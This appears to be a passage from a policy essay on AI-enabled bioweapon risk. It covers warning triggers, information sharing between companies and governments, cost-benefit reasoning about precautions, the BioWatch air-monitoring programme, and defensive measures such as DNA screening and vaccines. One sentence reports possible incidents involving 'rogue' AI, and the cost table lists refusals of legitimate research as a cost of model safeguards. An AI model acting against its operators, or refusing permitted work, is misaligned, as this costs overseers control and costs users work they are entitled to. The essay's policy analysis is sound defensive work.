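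| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | DNA suppliers and automated laboratories screen more orders and users |

The triggers concern the step from knowledge to practical work, where the evidence that AI helps is weakest. However, some of the actions they are meant to prompt would be needed before anyone could tell whether a trigger had been met. For example, the second trigger is supposed to prompt the introduction of tracing tools, but without those tools a DNA supplier would find it hard to know that AI had generated a sequence. Governments would do better to introduce such tools now and reserve the trigger for a faster response.

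Panjabi also discusses Bill Gates's warning that AI crossed several thresholds in 2026, including one for the ability to support a biological attack. Panjabi agrees that AI crossed a line but complains that there was no response, because nobody had decided what the response should be. This criticism is fairer of governments than of AI companies. Anthropic, for example, added stronger biology safeguards to recent models once it could no longer show that they were well below the level of concern.

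Anthropic acted because it could not rule out a danger, whereas Panjabi's third trigger requires proof that one exists. Anthropic's standard gives earlier warning of a catastrophic risk but produces more false alarms. It is better suited to precautions that are easy to take and reverse than to burdensome or permanent ones.

### How triggers fail

Vague wording lets people disagree about whether a trigger has been met. Panjabi's first trigger may already have been met, since the AI Security Institute reported that novices using AI had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. But the trial of 153 novices found no significant benefit, so others could argue that the trigger has not been met. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold has the same problem, because it depends on whether a model could "significantly" help someone with a basic technical background.

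Setting a numerical threshold for action does not help if the test is too weak to show whether it has been met. Suppose officials had agreed to act if the novice trial showed that AI significantly raised the odds of success. Because so few participants finished, the trigger would have failed about two times in three even if AI had doubled the odds. Officials therefore need to agree on how large the test should be as well as what result would make them act.

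Each trigger also needs a named person who checks the indicator and has the authority to start the response. American officials received a report about flight training in July 2001, but nobody had the job of connecting it to a plan. AI raises the same difficulty because a developer may see the first sign, a health agency may understand it best and a security service may have to respond. AITAC could monitor several indicators in Britain, but ministers would still have to decide who acts on them.

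The people responsible may also change the threshold when they are about to reach it. A developer has a commercial reason to do so if crossing the threshold would delay a product, though it may also have learned that the old threshold measured the wrong thing. Anthropic changed its threshold for new weapons in 2026, and the change alone does not show why. A developer can make such changes easier to judge by publishing the old and new wording together and testing its current model against both. If the model would have crossed the old threshold, an outside body should approve the change before release.

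### Sharing warnings

A trigger is of little use if the person responsible for it never receives the evidence. AI companies can see what users ask their models, and governments may know about a suspect's purchases, travel and contacts, but neither has all the evidence. Anthropic argues that companies now see threats that governments and international bodies cannot.

In the case of the research platform, Anthropic closed the accounts and shared its findings with government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator regained access within days. Sharing information with other companies matters because a user banned by one can turn to another, and a company without a warning must start its investigation from the beginning.

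The base-rate problem limits how much companies should send to governments. Passing on every flag would hide the serious cases among false alarms, much as irrelevant signals obscured the useful ones before Pearl Harbor. A company could instead report general trends regularly, without users' names, and refer individuals only when independent evidence supports the suspicion. Governments also need to share information with companies, because a company cannot recognise a suspicious supplier or institution that only the intelligence services know about. A government may be able to share a general warning without revealing its source.

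The newest US arrangement Panjabi describes is the White House Accord on Superintelligence, which President Donald Trump and the leaders of some of the country's largest AI companies signed on 6 October 2026. This voluntary agreement provides for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards, and it covers biosecurity among other risks. Panjabi objects that companies still largely decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk has become serious enough to act on.

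Voluntary disclosure also gives companies a reason not to search thoroughly for misuse. A company that searches carefully and publishes five cases will attract more criticism than one that finds none because it never searched. Parliament saw the limits of relying on companies' accounts on the day of McCallum's speech, when OpenAI told MPs that more incidents involving "rogue" AI might come to light. Those incidents differ from deliberate misuse, but officials depend on the company's records in both cases. A government that wants to compare companies should therefore ask how many cases each one found, how many users it checked, which methods it used and how often its reviewers overturned a flag.

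## Choosing precautions when the likelihood is unknown

Even complete records from every AI company would not show how likely a catastrophic attack is. Expert forecasts vary enormously, and officials have to decide what to fund and restrict before the forecasters agree.

### Treating a small chance as a certainty

In November 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney heard that Osama bin Laden had met a former chairman of Pakistan's atomic energy commission in Kandahar that August. When Cheney's advisers began to discuss how likely it was that the man had offered al Qaeda help with a nuclear weapon, Cheney interrupted them, according to the journalist Ron Suskind. If there was a 1% chance of this, he said, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron retells the story in a 2008 review for the London Review of Books.

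Waldron can see why this one-percent doctrine appeals to people. Analysts may never settle whether such a meeting led to anything, and if a city is destroyed while they investigate, nobody can undo it. Acting on a 1% chance is often right. A 1% chance of losing $5 trillion is an expected loss of $50 billion, which justifies a great deal of effort. Cheney's mistake was to treat the chance as a certainty, which makes the expected loss look a hundred times larger than it is and leads to too large a response.

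The doctrine also leaves officials with no way to set priorities, since every danger above the threshold counts as certain. US authorities suspected that al Qaeda was hiding the coordinates of targets in digital images. Soldiers filled Grand Central Station at various times in 2003 and the public alert level kept rising, but the suspicion came to almost nothing. Officials who applied the rule consistently would also have to treat a 1% chance that their response causes a disaster as certain, which would require them both to act and not to act. In practice, the doctrine's supporters applied it inconsistently. Bertram (2008) pointed out in *The one per cent doctrine* that they used it for military and terrorist threats but not for climate change.

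### Probability neglect and its exception

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a psychological explanation for such reactions. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argued that when people feel strong emotions, they think about how bad an outcome would be and too little about how likely it is. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, reported two experiments that support this. In one, people would pay about the same to remove a vividly described cancer risk from drinking water when the risk varied tenfold. In the other, people wanted the same payment to accept a painful but harmless electric shock whether its chance was 1% or 100%.

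Sunstein (2003) noted in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* that terrorists can produce public fear far greater than the harm they are likely to do. They seem to understand this. People can also make the opposite mistake of treating a real risk as if it did not exist.

Sunstein wants governments to consider a precaution's drawbacks as well as the harm it prevents. The drawbacks include "substitute risks", his term for hazards that a precaution creates or makes worse. For example, patients may die while regulators test a drug that would have saved them. A rule that kept scientists from using AI in biology could similarly delay a vaccine.

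This advice is hard to follow when nobody knows the probabilities. Sunstein suggested in a footnote that when people cannot assign probabilities at all, they might do well to follow the maximin principle, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A biological attack comes close to this case. But maximin ignores likelihood, so it has some of the same faults as Cheney's rule. It also gives no clear answer when both options could end terribly, as when a government must decide whether to restrict research that could help someone start an epidemic deliberately but might also lead to a cure for a natural one.

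Waldron also objects that Sunstein's cost-benefit method is unfair to the poor. Economists often value a life by what people would pay to avoid a risk of death, and poor people would pay less because they have less. The objection matters here because a contagious disease could kill many people in countries that can't afford protection.

### Working backwards from the cost

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart found a way to use cost-benefit analysis without first estimating how likely an attack is. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, start from the price of a measure and ask how often attacks would have to occur for it to pay for itself:

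break-even attacks per year = yearly cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of the risk removed)

They calculated that the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic counter-terrorism than before September 2001. They put the full cost of the September 2001 attacks, including deaths, damage and lost economic activity, at about $200 billion. If the extra spending halved the risk, the break-even rate for attacks of that size is:

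75 ÷ (200 × 0.5) = 0.75 a year

The table applies the same sum to other losses in their paper.

| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Break-even attacks per year | Equivalent to one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 | 29 hours |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 | 12 days |
| September 2001 | $200 billion | 0.75 | 16 months |
| Nuclear explosion at a major port | $1 trillion | 0.15 | 7 years |
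| Nuclear explosion in central New York | $5 trillion | 0.03 | 33 years |

These figures are the number of attacks that would have to happen without any security measures for the extra spending to break even, so they can't be compared directly with the number that did happen. The break-even rate is inversely proportional to the loss. For the costliest attack in the table, the extra spending breaks even if the yearly chance of such an attack without security measures is about 3%.

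Mueller and Stewart concluded that most of the increase in security spending was not justified. In the twelve years after September 2001, they counted 54 cases of Islamist terrorists planning or committing violence in the United States, in which 19 people were killed. They generously assumed that all security measures together removed 95% of the risk, which implies about 380 deaths without any security. At $6.5 million a life, the middle of the range they use, the loss from those deaths would be about $2.5 billion over twelve years, compared with $75 billion of extra spending in a single year. This estimate leaves out damage and disruption, but those would have to be enormous to close the gap.

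One reply is that officials stopped bigger plots and kept them secret. Mueller and Stewart doubt this, because police forces usually publicise their successes. The *Washington Post* reporter Dana Priest asked officials to describe undisclosed plots, even in general terms, and received no descriptions.

A better reply is that twelve years is too short to judge the rare attacks at the bottom of the table. Even if a nuclear attack had a 3% chance each year, there would be a 69% chance of none in twelve years. The record is therefore strong evidence that the extra spending did not pay for itself by stopping attacks like the Boston bombing, but almost no evidence about the rare attacks that could justify it. Mueller and Stewart think a terrorist nuclear attack is very unlikely, but their count of small plots does not show that it is.

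Mueller and Stewart are more convincing about individual measures. The FBI spent about $3 billion a year on counter-terrorism. If that removed 90% of the risk, it would pay for itself by preventing one attack on the scale of September 2001 every 60 years. Air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's work, and Mueller and Stewart judged that they added almost nothing to the alternatives, but stronger cockpit doors looked well worth the money.

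The method can also set a ceiling on spending against a human-caused epidemic. At $6.5 million a life, 100,000 deaths would cost $650 billion, so $1 trillion is a reasonable round figure for the total loss. The forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up survey then give these values for a new measure that halves the risk:

| Forecast | Yearly chance | Most the measure is worth per year |
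|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 0.005% | $25 million |
| Median | 0.3% | $1.5 billion |
| Upper quartile | 1% | $5 billion |

Under all three forecasts, a measure that cost $20 million a year would pay for itself and one that cost $10 billion would not. Officials need a better estimate of likelihood only for measures priced in between. These figures are rough, because a severe pandemic could cost far more than $1 trillion and the forecasts include laboratory accidents. The assumption that a measure would halve the risk is the hardest to defend.

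### Costs that budgets leave out

Security measures can cause harms that don't appear in a budget. In an earlier article, *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart cited an estimate that 2,300 people died by the end of 2003 because fear and the extra screening put them off flying. That is close to the number killed at the World Trade Center.

Other harms are political. Waldron argues that the one-percent doctrine can be used to justify torture. Many opponents of torture make an exception when it is certain that a prisoner knows where a nuclear bomb is about to go off. If officials may treat a 1% suspicion as certainty, the exception covers almost anyone they suspect.

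The public may accept such measures when other people bear the burden. In a survey reported in *Sacrificing Civil Liberties to Reduce Terrorism Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2003) found that support for profiling airline passengers rose when it would spare other passengers long delays. A cost-benefit calculation that simply adds up everyone's time would favour profiling for the same reason, although the people singled out might reasonably object.

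Security scholars such as Claudia Aradau and Rens van Munster criticise precaution more broadly. They argue that governments increasingly justify present restrictions by imagining future attacks, which nobody can disprove. They add that when experts present these imagined futures as technical findings, the public has less chance to debate a political choice. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) similarly complain that nightmare scenarios have taken over policy on CBRN weapons.

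A government that refuses to imagine attacks will prepare only for those it has already suffered, as was largely the case before September 2001. Governments should therefore not abandon precaution, but the criticism is a good reason to treat precautions differently according to who bears the burden. Taxpayers share the cost of a vaccine stockpile, and nobody loses a right. Watching scientists because of their nationality or employer puts the whole burden on those scientists, nearly all of whom are innocent. A government that wants such a power should have to show stronger evidence, allow appeals, and set a date when the power expires unless legislators renew it.

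### BioWatch

A government can keep a precaution for a long time without knowing whether it is worth the money, as the US has done with BioWatch, a programme that tests city air for signs of a biological attack. According to DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* (2026), such an attack might otherwise go unnoticed until people fell ill, when treatment would be less effective. Workers collect filters from more than 600 air samplers every day, and laboratories test the filters for specific biological agents. The network operates in over 30 metropolitan areas and, by the department's account, protects about a third of the population.

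DHS planned to award $35 million in BioWatch grants for the 2026 fiscal year. The grants pay for local staff, vehicles and some laboratory work, but not for the department's own contracts and logistics, so the program's full cost is higher.

Attempts to improve the system have gone badly. DHS planned a third generation that would collect and analyse samples automatically, at an estimated lifetime cost of $5.7 billion, according to *Life-Cycle Cost Of Next-Generation DHS Bio-Detection Program Pegged At $5.7 Billion* in the trade newspaper Defense Daily. DHS later cancelled this version and kept the existing samplers (Defense Daily, *Despite Canceling Next-Generation Bio-Detection System, DHS Examining Upgrades, Advances To BioWatch*). Congressional auditors found limitations in the key technologies of a second replacement, Biological Detection for the 21st Century (Defense Daily, *GAO Cites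 Technical Shortcomings In Emerging DHS Biodefense Program*), and DHS paused it to reassess what the department needed (*DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*).

The existing system, BioWatch, has also had poor reviews. The department's inspector general found that it did not cover the whole country, that it could detect only a limited range of threats and that routine large-scale exercises had stopped, according to Defense Daily's *DHS IG Identifies Shortcomings In DHS Bio-Threat Detection Program*. If no attack ever comes, the loss of the exercises may be the most serious of these shortcomings, because practice in working together would help the same officials in a natural outbreak.

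BioWatch does better under Mueller and Stewart's formula than these reviews might suggest. Suppose an attack would cost $200 billion and early warning would save a tenth of that. The $35 million in grants would then pay for itself if such an attack were likely once in about 570 years. If early warning saved only 1%, the attack would have to be likely once in 57 years. The average saving must account for attacks the network would miss, and the inspector general's findings suggest there could be many. The cancelled system was harder to justify. Its $5.7 billion cost, spread over 20 years, is $285 million a year, and DHS should have weighed that against the system's improvement over the old samplers, not over having no detection at all.

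BioWatch is still running. The troubled Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office was in charge of it when DHS (2026) offered $10 million in grants for the programme in April. By July, the programme had moved to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and the new grant agreements were due to run until July 2031. Governments seldom drop a security measure. In a 2014 paper for the Cato Institute, Mueller and Stewart suggested that decision-makers seem to fear the reaction if they relax one, even when it is not cost-effective. An official who closed BioWatch would save a modest sum each year but take the blame for any attack that followed.

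### Options against an AI-enabled attack

Two American reports published in August 2026 set out what governments could do about AI and biological weapons. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, written for Harvard's Belfer Center, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue that a country can discourage biological attacks by making them less likely to succeed, spread or benefit the attacker. RAND's report recommends nine measures and also treats public-health preparedness as a deterrent, according to Owens (2026) in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*.

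This kind of deterrence should work best on a state that expects to gain from an attack. It would probably have less effect on a cult that wants the world to end, or on someone who would be satisfied with a few deaths. It is therefore safer to judge the measures by how much harm they would prevent, and to treat any deterrence as a bonus.

| Measure | Benefit if no attack comes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
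| Testing and safeguards for AI models | Small | Compliance, and refusals of legitimate research questions |
| Restricted access to the riskiest biological data | Small | Slower open research |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Small | Checks on suppliers and their customers |
| Disease monitoring | Earlier warning of natural outbreaks | Permanent funding, false alarms |
| Attribution | Better evidence about the origin of any outbreak | Specialist laboratories and shared data |
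| Medical and public-health readiness | Faster response to any epidemic | Capacity that stands idle between emergencies |

The Belfer Center proposes a federal law that requires developers of the most capable AI models to test them for biological risks before release, watch for misuse afterwards and report incidents. It would also offer tax credits and some legal protection to companies that accept independent audits. The proposal goes well beyond the voluntary White House accord.

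In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, the bioengineering researcher Kaelber (2026) doubts that stronger safeguards on leading general-purpose models, or slower development, would do much against biological threats. He argues that chatbots are not the AI tools that matter most for biological design. This objection is fair when the attackers are trained scientists, but weaker when they are not, because chatbots have helped people without that training write feasible plans.

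Restricting data would affect specialist tools more directly, but it would also make some legitimate research harder. RAND's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Owens that open biological data had been good for science and that only legitimate scientists should get the most easily misused datasets. Somebody has to decide who counts as legitimate, and researchers at poor or little-known institutions are the most likely to be denied access. Some companies already impose similar limits. Anthropic, for example, does not offer protein design to the general public in its most capable model, even though the same ability helps in developing drugs.

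An advantage of screening DNA orders is that it doesn't depend on which AI model, if any, a customer used. Panjabi notes that AI has not removed the need for physical materials and a laboratory, and suppliers are one of the points where a computer design becomes physical. The Belfer Center wants the law to require checks on both customers and orders, with common standards abroad. A Senate bill on screening made no progress between January and October 2026.

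The case for these three preventive measures rests almost entirely on the attacks they would stop, but that may well be enough to justify them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's influenza scenario, where AI gave non-experts a great deal of help, stronger model safeguards and mandatory DNA screening cut the median forecast of the annual risk of an epidemic by 0.85 percentage points. At $1 trillion per epidemic, that reduction is worth $8.5 billion a year, far more than screening is likely to cost. It would be worth much less if AI gave less help.

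### Measures that pay off anyway

The value of monitoring, attribution and medical readiness depends less on the likelihood of an attack, because they also help with natural outbreaks. Suppose a monitoring network costs $1 billion a year and would reduce the harm from a $1 trillion attack by 10%. If it had no other use, it would break even at a 1% yearly chance of attack. If it also saved $600 million a year by catching natural outbreaks early, the break-even chance would fall to 0.4%. If it saved more than $1 billion a year this way, it would be worth buying even if no attack ever came.

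BioWatch tests the air for particular agents, which limits its everyday use. The Belfer Center instead recommends testing wastewater and using genetic sequencing that can detect diseases nobody was looking for. It also proposes a trust fund to keep funding steady between emergencies. A natural outbreak would show whether such a network worked, whereas BioWatch has never had a comparable test of its main purpose.

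Attribution means finding out whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and where it came from. It might deter a state that feared retaliation. It could also keep a government from mistaking a natural epidemic for an attack and retaliating against an innocent country. The Belfer Center wants to turn an existing US research programme on signs of genetic engineering into a permanent service.

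Medical readiness is useful in the widest range of cases. The Belfer Center's proposals include prototype vaccines for the most worrying families of viruses, faster clinical trials in an emergency and a reserve of private laboratories and factories that the government could call on. Kaelber has doubts about model safeguards but agrees on medical readiness, and calls the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses the cornerstone of defence against biological risks from AI.

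The Belfer Center is too optimistic when it says that innovation and security do not compete. This is mostly true of vaccines and monitoring, which use the same laboratories and skills as the biotechnology industry, but less true of restrictions on data and models. The Center also accepts in its report that regulation often brings compliance costs. None of the measures in the table is aimed mainly at chemical attacks. Disease monitoring and vaccines would do little against a nerve agent, although safeguards on AI models and well-prepared hospitals would still help.

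*Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra 2026, RAND) argues for building several layers of defence before anyone proves that AI-enabled bioweapons work. The argument is strongest for vaccines, factories and monitoring networks, because they take years to put in place and would be useful even if the threat turned out to be exaggerated. Officials can wait for better evidence before imposing the most burdensome restrictions on research, if legislators have already given them the power to act quickly.
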